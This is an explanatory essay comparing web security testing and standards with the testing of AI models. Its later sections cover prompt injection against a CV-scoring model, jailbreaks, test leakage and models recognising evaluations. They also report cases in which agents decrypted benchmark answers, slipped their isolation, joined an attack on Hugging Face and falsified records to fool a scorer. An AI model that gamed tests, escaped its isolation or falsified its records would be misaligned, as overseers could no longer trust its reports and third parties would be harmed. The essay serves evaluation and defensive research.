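SQL injection has probably become less common, though that depends on what researchers count. *Tracking Software Security Topics* (2024) found that CVE reports about it fell sharply after 2009, while reports of cross-site scripting went up and down. This fits the NCSC's view that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010. In OWASP's rankings, injection fell from first place in 2017 to fifth in 2025, even though the category had since absorbed cross-site scripting.

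Other figures show more continuity. *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* (2021) found that vulnerabilities had changed "very little from 2005 to 2019". But it compared characteristics such as whether an attack works over a network, so it might have missed a fall in one weakness. *Web Application Weakness Ontology Based on Vulnerability Data* (2022) examined 13,346 web application vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. Of the 127 weaknesses, 11 accounted for over 70% of these vulnerabilities, with cross-site scripting at 27.6%, SQL injection at 9.9% and CSRF at 5.8%. SQL injection can remain a serious danger even if it becomes rarer. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) cites a study of the same decade that consistently ranked it the most dangerous weakness.

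MITRE's annual list of dangerous weaknesses seems to show the old web flaws getting worse. Security Magazine published the 2019 ranking, and the later figures come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025):

| Weakness | Rank in 2019 | Rank in 2025 | CVE entries known to be under attack, 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 6 | 2 | 4 |
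| CSRF | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The 2025 list draws on 39,080 CVE records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). But a weakness can rise in the ranking because others fall. Several broad entries, such as "improper input validation", ranked above SQL injection in 2019. If analysts now file those flaws under narrower headings, SQL injection moves up without becoming more common. The records also leave out most websites that companies write for themselves, and they depend on which products researchers choose to examine.

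OWASP's list has the opposite problem, because a weakness can drop off it while still common. In 2017 OWASP removed unvalidated redirects along with CSRF. These redirects let an attacker use a trusted site's link to send visitors elsewhere. Testers had found them in about 8% of applications, according to Infosec Institute's *OWASP top 10 application security risks*.

The clearest declines are in weaknesses that a framework can prevent by default, such as SQL injection and CSRF. OWASP believes standard login frameworks are reducing authentication failures too. Broken access control, which frameworks can't prevent so easily, still ranks first. NVISO adds that modern applications combine many services, so developers can be wrong about which one should check permissions. If awareness and testing had caused most of the decline in the other flaws, access control should have improved more than it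 has. However, access control is also harder for outsiders to test, so this comparison may understate the effect of testing.

Finifter and Wagner provide more direct evidence in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*. They looked for flaws in nine versions of the same web application by reading the code and using an automated tool. Protections that a framework applied automatically, including those against CSRF, seemed to work, while those that programmers had to apply themselves made little difference. Nine programs are a small sample, but they all did the same job, which removes one of the main problems with comparing real websites.

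Willison (2018), a co-creator of the web framework Django, responded to the news about CSRF with "Defaults really do matter". Ryan Barnett of the internet company Akamai was less convinced. In Dark Reading's *New OWASP Top 10 List Includes Three New Web Vulns*, he said that developers often left framework protections unused or applied them incorrectly, and that attackers could use cross-site scripting to get around CSRF defences. His first objection is strongest for protections that programmers have to switch on.

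Since 2020, Chrome's default settings have also blocked many CSRF attacks by withholding a site's login cookies from most requests that other sites trigger. This doesn't explain why CSRF was already uncommon in 2017. Safer frameworks are probably the main reason for that decline, but testers may have contributed, because their findings showed framework developers which defences to build.

### Widely used, partly effective

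Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, calls the whole approach of setting security standards and testing systems against them "at best a partial success", though still the closest thing anyone has to an answer. This assessment appears in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper written for Microsoft in 2025. The Orange Book and the card industry's scans support Baker's view. It mostly doesn't apply to CVE, since a CVE number doesn't certify that anything is secure.

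Stewart Gloster is more positive in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, arguing that cybersecurity "found its footing" by turning good practice into adaptable standards. That fairly describes how the OWASP projects work. Adaptability helps a standard stay relevant, but a standard can stay relevant without preventing many attacks.

ISO 9000 shows that a standard can spread without changing much about the companies that adopt it. Timmermans and Epstein cite research on Japanese companies that paid for the audit as a marketing move and didn't change how they were managed. Some company officials called the certificate an "empty shell", but it still helped them win business. A website security seal can likewise be worth buying because it attracts customers, even if it doesn't make the site more secure.

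*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws on 2022 workshops about standards in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. It notes that a lenient standard may spread widely but achieve little, while a very strict one may not spread at all. Businesses also tend to do the least a standard allows. When regulators let large banks choose their level of debt within a permitted range, the banks typically chose the riskiest level. The report recommends accrediting certifiers so that firms can't simply look for the most lenient one. But under the Common Criteria, vendors could still shop around even though the laboratories were accredited.

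Publicity may work better than private warnings. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak enforcement three times a year. Of 98 countries it had listed, 72 had made enough reforms to be removed. Removal shows that a country improved its rules and enforcement, but not necessarily that criminals laundered less money there. The web seal companies did nearly the opposite of publicizing failures, replacing a failed site's seal with an invisible image.

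To resolve the dilemma, Martin proposes different standards for different levels of risk. About fifteen years ago, British guidance told struggling small businesses to defend themselves as if a hostile state might attack, which they could not have afforded. Martin also warns that very demanding requirements can keep new companies out of a market.

The card industry already asks less of small merchants. The lighter checks saved money, but the smallest merchants suffered most of the card data thefts in the mid-2000s. Each theft from a small shop probably exposed fewer cards, but the total could still be large. Martin admits that no country has found a good solution for small businesses. Safer software defaults may be part of one, because they protect shop owners without requiring them to understand security.

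It is also hard to tell which standards are worth the cost. Martin told Microsoft that measures of what works are "very, very hard to come by". When a security chief proposes a new defence, the board asks how much harm it will prevent, and usually nobody knows. Narayanan and colleagues suggest starting with simple comparisons, such as how often different organisations suffer security incidents, and improving them as more data come in. Britain has begun to do this with insurance claims under Cyber Essentials, although firms that choose certification may have been more careful anyway. Researchers have the same problem with green building certificates, since developers also have commercial reasons to save energy. Cyber attackers also change their methods, so a defence that worked well in last year's figures may prevent less harm next year.

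## How testing an AI model differs from testing a website

Web testers can usually assume that a site will respond to the same input the same way tomorrow, and that it will respond to a tester as it would to any other visitor, but AI evaluators can't assume either. The table compares OWASP's SQL injection test, applied to the phone directory page, with a similar test of David C's example of a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score CVs.

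| | SQL injection in the phone page | Prompt injection in the CV scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to try | Form fields, cookies and other values that reach the database | Any text the model reads, including attachments |
| Change | Add a quotation mark to the phone number | Hide a line in an unqualified candidate's CV telling the model to approve it |
| Sign of a flaw | A database error or a different result | A better score than the same CV gets without the line |
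| Repetition | Needed mainly when a delay is the only clue | Always needed, because the score can vary between runs |
| Variations | Many, but all must follow the grammar of SQL | Any wording in any language |
| Check after a repair | Read the code to see whether the query uses parameters | Run many attacks again and compare success rates |

A web tester would find the steps of the second test familiar, but its results are harder to interpret.

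### The same attack can fail and then work

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a flaw may appear only some of the time, and an attack that fails on one run can work on the next. Web test results can vary too, even when the flaws don't change. The scanner SpiderSapien found two flaws in one run and nine in another because the scanner itself behaved differently.

Suppose an attack works with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a tester makes 300 tries and none works, the highest value of *p* that the tester can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

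`(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01`

The attack could therefore still succeed about 1% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

| Tries without a success | Success rate still possible | Attacker's chance within 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
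| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Real attackers break the independence assumption because they learn from each try. Suppose 1% of all possible wordings fool the CV scorer every time and the rest never do. A tester who picks wordings at random will measure a success rate of about 1%. An attacker who finds a working wording after a hundred or so tries can reuse it in every later application, and it will work every time. An attacker who can see that the model noticed the hidden line and ignored it can also make the next version look more like the recruiter's own instructions. The limits in the table therefore apply only to attacks like those the tester tried, and even 30,000 weak attempts may be poor evidence of how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

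Published results also show that the formula can be badly wrong. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company has since replaced. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to work, eight attempts would have given a 79% chance of at least one success. The measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts. Some attacks or tasks were probably much harder than others, so repeated attempts at the hard ones kept failing. Evaluators therefore have to test repeated attempts directly, because they can't calculate that risk from the success rate of a single attempt.

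With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack never worked in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. A customer who saw only the coding result could make the same mistake as an office that bought Windows NT for its C2 grade and then connected it to a network.

An operator can also limit how many tries an attacker gets. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so an operator who logs failed attempts to use the system's tools may catch the attacker early. Web security teams already monitor systems this way, and the monitoring is more valuable when an attack needs many attempts.

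Chance affects a model's results even when nobody is attacking it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. All five could do the tasks, since each succeeded at least once in every group when given four tries.

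These figures show that a model can score well on single tries and still behave unreliably. They don't measure how often models fail at everyday work, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong.

One lesson from OWASP's verification standard is that a system should be able to clearly meet or fail each requirement. This is harder to apply to AI models because their responses vary by chance, so a developer can't show that a model will never follow a hidden instruction. But an AI requirement can be definite if it states the highest acceptable attack success rate, the number of attempts and the kind of attacker.

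### Repairs that only reduce the problem

A programmer can fix the faulty phone query by changing the code that causes the fault, but a developer whose CV scorer follows hidden instructions has no equivalent line of code to change. Retraining the model or filtering the CVs may make attacks succeed less often, but neither guarantees that a reworded attack will fail. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

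Retraining can also change behaviour that the developer meant to leave alone, so repeating only the test that failed isn't enough. New versions of a model often get better in one area and worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5, but did worse in conversations about surveillance and influence operations. A new version involves far more changes than a single repair, but the developer has to check for side effects after either.

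The most encouraging lesson from web security is that SQL injection and CSRF became less common largely because frameworks prevented them by default. No known default does the same for prompt injection, at least in the model itself.

The lesson still applies to the ordinary software around the model. David C compares a language model to a *confused deputy*, a program that has special permissions and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what they can do. For example, the recruiter's program could let the model rank CVs but require a person to send the invitations. A tester can check that rule much as they would check a database query, because the program either gives the model a way to send invitations or doesn't.

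By the time SQL injection attacks peaked, websites had been using databases for years, but few had protected themselves. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if developers add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection.

### Tests that leak

Anyone can read OWASP's testing guide, but a website won't do better on the tests unless its programmers fix something. Publishing an AI test, however, can spoil it. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the web, which may include the answers, and a model that has memorised them may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

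A model that can search the web may find a test's answers while taking it. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that its answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that the model got around the test using the same reasoning ability the test was meant to measure.

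Some researchers now keep most of their questions private; Kelly and colleagues, for example, released only about 20% of theirs. This protects the test, but outsiders can't check the unreleased questions or adapt them the way testing firms did with OWASP's entries. Web security showed that free, open documents spread easily, but that lesson applies less to AI tests. One compromise is to publish how a test works and keep the questions secret.

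Even a description of a test method may affect later results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety tests, though their output never mentioned that they were being tested. Nobody has shown that published methods have the same effect when they are a tiny part of a model's training data, but evaluators can't assume that publishing them is harmless.

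### Models that recognise tests

To fool a seal company's scanner, a website owner had to add two lines to the server's settings, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

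These scores depend partly on the choice of records. All the models tended to rate records produced by Claude models as more like real use, and which model produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Also, a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested unprompted.

Researchers therefore also look for cases in which models themselves raise the possibility that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming, the hidden pursuit of a model's own goals. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models within months.

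A model can also recognise a test without saying so, so Anthropic uses tools that examine what is happening inside it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model found signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced something it did. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. The paper complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. This is a serious omission because test results are too reassuring if a model behaves better during tests, and too alarming if it takes more risks because nothing seems real.

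The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that test recognition had so far had "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* summarises work in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The edits made little difference to the models' answers. But a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions.

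Changing a model's written reasoning may miss part of the effect of the model recognizing that it is being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a program uses, more often during tests than in ordinary work. They then regenerated the models' reasoning until it no longer mentioned testing. One model still used type hints more often in tests, by 7 percentage points, and a smaller model by 65 points. Because the researchers trained this habit deliberately, the result shows that such hidden effects are possible but not how common they are.

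Newer models may also react more strongly than older ones to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls the findings tentative. But if the result holds more widely, studies of older models could underestimate this effect in newer ones.

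If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, testers can't infer from its behaviour in the test how it will behave in use. Web scans miss many flaws, but a flaw that a scanner triggers is normally there for an attacker too, and a repaired query stays repaired after the tester leaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model seemed to recognise the test.

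*The Evaluation Differential* suggests a less drastic response, which is for auditors to replace a general score with a narrower claim that the evidence can support. This resembles an older lesson from the Common Criteria, that a certificate is useful only if readers know what the evaluators examined.

### Agents that investigated the scoring

In July 2026 some AI agents went much further than recognising a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove they succeeded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another had communicated through a shared system for installing software, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seemed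 to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the software in the required way. Within hours, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag without breaking into anything. But they expected the scorer to read the records of their work and reject a flag obtained this way. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not built this check. The agents looked for ways to replace the target software, change the records or interfere with the scoring. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

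These figures are approximate. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts using AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

Web testers also keep records so that others can check their work, and AI evaluators should do the same. But AI evaluators also have to keep the records and the scorer out of reach of the system they are testing, and check that their tasks can be completed. A broken web test usually produces a false alarm or misses a flaw, whereas these impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

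### Tests for dangerous skills

Most web security tests look for flaws, whereas capability evaluations measure what a model can do. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon may be working exactly as its training led it to, with no flaw for a programmer to repair. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological skills, one for known types of weapon and one for new types. It treated the model as having reached only the first and released it with extra biological safeguards.

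An evaluator who fails to find a dangerous skill hasn't shown that the model lacks it, just as a penetration test that finds no flaws doesn't show that a website is secure. Better instructions or tools might bring the skill out. Unlike a website, a model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

Publishing a flaw's details once a fix is out works less well for AI models. If an evaluator published a model's correct answers about making a weapon, the answers would still be dangerous after the developer had changed the model. Evaluators therefore can't publish their full results on the most dangerous skills, and readers have to trust their judgement more than they would with an ordinary software flaw. The summary of the Opus 5.5 system card says certain weaknesses kept the model below the second threshold, but it doesn't describe them. Evaluators can still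 publish the success rates of most prompt injection attacks.

### Who decides what counts as a pass?

Everyone can agree that a visitor to the phone directory should not be able to read the rest of the database. The requirement for the CV scorer is nearly as simple, because the recruiter decides which instructions it should follow. The lesson that testers need clear requirements is easy to apply in cases like these, but much harder to apply to a model's general behaviour, because people disagree about what the model should do.

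Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks (those useful to both defenders and attackers) more often than any other model Anthropic compared it with. It also refused malicious requests least often. A company testing its own defences might consider this an improvement, while someone worried about criminals might not. A test can measure both rates, but it can't determine how many harmful answers are acceptable in exchange for more useful ones.

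Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that it is misleading to treat AI evaluations as standards. In other technical fields, they say, evaluations check whether something meets an agreed standard, whereas in AI, evaluations come first and take the standard's place. A developer can write its own test, or choose a favourable one from the many available, and present a good score as evidence of safety. Whoever writes a test also chooses whose harms matter and which languages and cultures to consider, and the people affected may have had no say in those choices.

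Abdu and Jacobs add that companies can use the language of standards to delay regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was far less developed than the testing of cars and aeroplanes, and called for more funding for measurement. They see this as an argument for putting off rules and leaving industry experts at the centre. But Amodei could be right that the tests were immature, even if the argument suited Anthropic.

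Useful tests often come before formal agreement, and this is the best reply to Abdu and Jacobs. OWASP published a full testing guide four years before its verification standard, and a consultancy's chief executive wrote the first Top 10 without reliable statistics. The Orange Book settled the requirements first, and people then argued for years about what they meant. Early tests can show which requirements are practical to check and where people disagree.

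Abdu and Jacobs accept part of this. They say that governing through evaluation "is not the problem" in itself, and that standards depend on good evaluations. But they want agreed standards to come first, and they want the public and experts in the relevant harms to help write them. They also warn that copying the procedures of standards bodies wouldn't remove the political disagreements, and acknowledge that powerful companies have influenced conventional standards too.

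A failed test can be useful without a formal standard, but a passed test is harder to interpret without one. If a hidden line of text gets a model to approve an unqualified candidate, the recruiter has learned something useful. Calling a model safe enough to release requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the company selling the model shouldn't make that decision alone. OWASP's volunteers faced a milder version of this problem when buyers started writing the Top 10 into contracts.

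## Shared names, risk lists and testing guides for AI

AI security has adopted most of the types of standards used in web security, and often the same people run them. Matteo Meucci, who led the later editions of OWASP's web testing guide, is one of two leaders of its AI Testing Guide. The new documents must cover flaws that vary between runs and seldom have a complete fix, which affects even the simple task of naming a flaw.

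### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

In early 2025, GitLab fixed a flaw in its software, which programmers use to store code and track tasks. An attacker could use prompt injection to read a private "issue", GitLab's word for a task or bug report. The flaw's CVE record, reproduced in the European vulnerability database GCVE, lists the affected versions, so a company running version 17.8.1 can see that it needs 17.8.2.

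By contrast, someone who gets ChatGPT to give instructions it should refuse to give has found a *jailbreak*, which gets no CVE number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* let each numbering authority describe which vulnerabilities it covers. OpenAI is the authority for its own products, and its policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). People can report these through other channels. OpenAI also generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers.

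The rule about servers makes sense if CVE numbers are meant to tell customers what to install, but Microsoft follows a different rule. In June 2025 it gave the number CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw that could make its Copilot assistant leak a company's data after reading an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install. Whether a prompt injection flaw appears in the CVE list therefore depends partly on which company makes the product.

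NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends keeping most model failures out of the list. NVIDIA proposes two tests:

1. Has the model failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security guarantee?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no. Any model that strangers can query freely is open to jailbreaks, so giving each model a number for this would add no information. In the terms used for web flaws, susceptibility to jailbreaks is a weakness rather than a vulnerability. NVIDIA compares the model to a database during an SQL injection attack. The database works as designed, and the mistake is in the application that passed on the query. The one exception NVIDIA allows is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, so that a hidden trigger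 makes it misbehave. Users can look for that specific file and delete it.

The second test is good, but the first is less convincing. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, so a jailbreak defeats something the model was intended to do. The database comparison also has a gap, because a programmer can completely fix the faulty query but has no equivalent fix for prompt injection. NVIDIA releases models itself, and its proposal would reduce the number of flaws attributed to them.

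In January 2025 the CVE Program's AI working group was drafting a position on the question for the board. By October it had a draft "playbook" on issues such as prompt injection. According to CVE Program minutes, the group believed that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models. This view is close to NVIDIA's position and fits the GitLab case. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, then at CISA, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

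Even the AI flaws that have CVE numbers are hard to count. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain and those about attacks on AI itself. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security vendor Zafran, explains why so many AI flaws have no CVE record. A CVE record is designed for a defect with a clear cause, steps that reproduce it, a list of affected versions and a vendor who will fix it. An AI failure, however, may depend on the model, the documents it retrieved, the tools it could use or all of these together.

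### Classes before lists

Several other schemes give identifiers to AI security problems, but most of them name kinds of problem rather than individual flaws.

| Scheme | What it names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in a particular product | The GitLab flaw |
| CWE | A type of mistake by a developer | CWE-1427, failing to neutralise input used in a prompt |
| MITRE ATLAS | A method that attackers use | AML.T0051, prompt injection |
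| NIST's taxonomy | A class of attack, by the attacker's aim and access | Indirect prompt injection, through a document or web page |
| AI Vulnerability Database | A failure found in a model or AI system, including bias | A report of biased output from one model |

MITRE, Microsoft and others published the forerunner of ATLAS in 2020. ATLAS groups attack methods by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting access or stealing data, and adds case studies and recommended defences. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) bases automated prompt injection tests on those defences and runs them during development.

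NIST's taxonomy, last revised in March 2025, defines its classes more strictly. It separates systems that predict or classify from those that generate text or images, then sorts attacks by their aim: to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong results, extract private information or, for generative systems, make it do something its developer has forbidden. The same attack may serve more than one aim. For example, a hidden instruction in a web page can make an assistant leak a user's email or stop working.

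In 1999, Mann and Christey advised the security industry to list flaws first and classify them later. For AI models, most of the effort has gone into classifying flaws before listing them. One reason is that there was little to list. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's language model list, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project began. Another reason is that nobody has settled what counts as one entry. If the same wording jailbreaks five models, a list could record one flaw or five, and a new version of any model might no longer have it. MITRE's list of intrusion events failed over a similar disagreement.

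The AI Vulnerability Database, run by a non-profit, is the closest to the list that Mann and Christey wanted. It accepts failures that CVE would reject, such as a model that gives different answers about men and women. But it too came with its own taxonomy, divided into security, ethics and performance. The taxonomy may be more widely used than the entries, since Garak, a free scanner for language models that NVIDIA maintains, labels its attacks with the database's categories.

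AI applications have followed the advice more closely. Some prompt injection flaws already had CVE numbers when MITRE wrote CWE-1427, and the entry cites some of them. According to Cisco, a working group now reviews proposals for AI entries in public on GitHub.

Even so, it can be hard to tell which category a flaw belongs in. According to the CWE entry, reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, a jailbreak may have a different root cause and belong under another CWE number. An attack that arrives in a third party's document may also belong elsewhere, if the real mistake was to trust the document. The CV scorer that reads a candidate's hidden instruction could fit either category. In 1996, Bishop and Bailey found the same problem with classifications of ordinary software flaws.

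### Reporting a flaw that affects many models

A CVE number usually refers to a flaw in one vendor's product, but a jailbreak may work on models from several companies, because the companies trained them in similar ways on similar text. In 2023, researchers used open models to find strings of characters that disabled the models' refusals, and some also worked on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anyone who finds such a jailbreak has to contact each developer separately, and some are slow to answer, as xAI was with Adversa.

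Shayne Longpre and a large group of AI and security researchers proposed a remedy in March 2025, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It has three parts:

- Finders would use a standard report form that states which system they tested, how to reproduce the flaw and who might be affected.
- Developers would open disclosure programmes that accept safety problems as well as security flaws, and would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.
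- A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might have the flaw.

The form would do some of what a CVE record does without requiring anyone to agree on a classification first. The promise not to sue matters because many developers' terms of use forbid the probing that finds jailbreaks. Parts of the plan already exist. Anthropic has paid for reports of certain jailbreaks since 2024, but reports to a programme like that go only to Anthropic.

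The coordination centre is the hardest part. The CERT Coordination Center, which does this job for software, can usually wait for a fix before publishing. If no developer can fully fix a jailbreak, an AI centre would have to decide whether to publish details of an attack that still works or withhold them from smaller developers, who may hear of the flaw last. It would also need funding, which CVE has only managed to get by relying on one government.

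### OWASP's Top 10 for language models

OWASP published its first Top 10 for applications built on large language models in August 2023. Volunteers wrote up 43 possible threats and voted in several rounds until ten were left. Steve Wilson said in an article carried by Malware News that, for the second edition, the team surveyed practitioners about new risks that its data might not yet show. That edition dropped model theft and added two new categories, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

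The present edition came out in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives all the ranks:

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Roughly what it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model disobey its operator |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals private data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools or permissions than its job needs |
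| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or library from elsewhere is unsafe |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone has corrupted what the model learned |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Cheap requests run up large costs |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | People or programs act on wrong answers |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A user can extract instructions meant to stay hidden |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The store of documents the model searches is open to tampering |
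| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output, for instance by running a script in it |

For the first time, the team checked the practitioners' vote against recorded incidents. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and automated classifiers could sort 6,639 of them. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the team didn't want one year of messy data to outweigh the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

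The rankings based on the practitioners' vote and on incidents agreed on disclosure of sensitive information. They differed most on misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which was near the top based on incidents. Misinformation rose two places. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

A weighted average of the ranks would have been very unlikely to keep prompt injection in first place. If it came first in the vote and eleventh in the incident data, its average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, while a risk that came second in both would average 2. The team presumably combined scores instead, so that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low score in the incident data.

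OWASP explains the mismatch by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That may be right, but the count would also be low if prompt injection were rarely harmful, or if few victims reported it. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, which makes it harder to credit the defences for the low count.

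The low count may also be partly due to the rules for CVE numbers and where the team looked. Public vulnerability databases list many flaws in software that customers install, but far fewer in hosted AI services, where many prompt injection attacks take place, because companies such as OpenAI generally don't give those flaws CVE numbers. If so, the incidents are weak evidence against the practitioners' decision to put prompt injection first, though this wouldn't show that the decision was right.

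People who sell remedies still help to write and promote the list, as they did with the web Top 10. Steve Wilson is a senior executive at Exabeam, a security company. OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors along with the list. Its press release quotes a co-founder of Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, as saying that excessive agency's third place "tells enterprises where to start". This case is milder than the 2017 dispute over attack protection, because incident data supported the higher rank and developers can reduce excessive agency by removing permissions, without buying anything.

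Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, criticizes the advice itself. He worries that companies will respond to the list by adding approval steps to everything, and argues that an agent needs some freedom to notice and repair its own mistakes. An agent that can't issue refunds won't learn to issue them correctly. But this is a reason to limit restrictions, not to abandon them, since a company can let an agent repair its own code and still deny it access to the bank account.

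In December 2025 OWASP added a separate Top 10 for AI agents, which can use tools and carry memories from one session to the next. Its risks include hijacking of an agent's goal, failures that spread from one agent to others, and "rogue agents", which depart from what their operators intended. The 2026 list now covers models used as components of an application, refers readers to the agent list when the model acts on its own, and advises many companies to use both.

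### The AI Testing Guide

The OWASP AI Testing Guide came out in November 2025. Its entries have codes, like those in the web guide, and OWASP's repository holds 32 of them in four layers:

| Layer | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompt injection, hallucinations, limits on what an agent may do |
| Model | 7 | Poisoned training data, goal alignment |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Tampering with the supply chain, exhausting resources |
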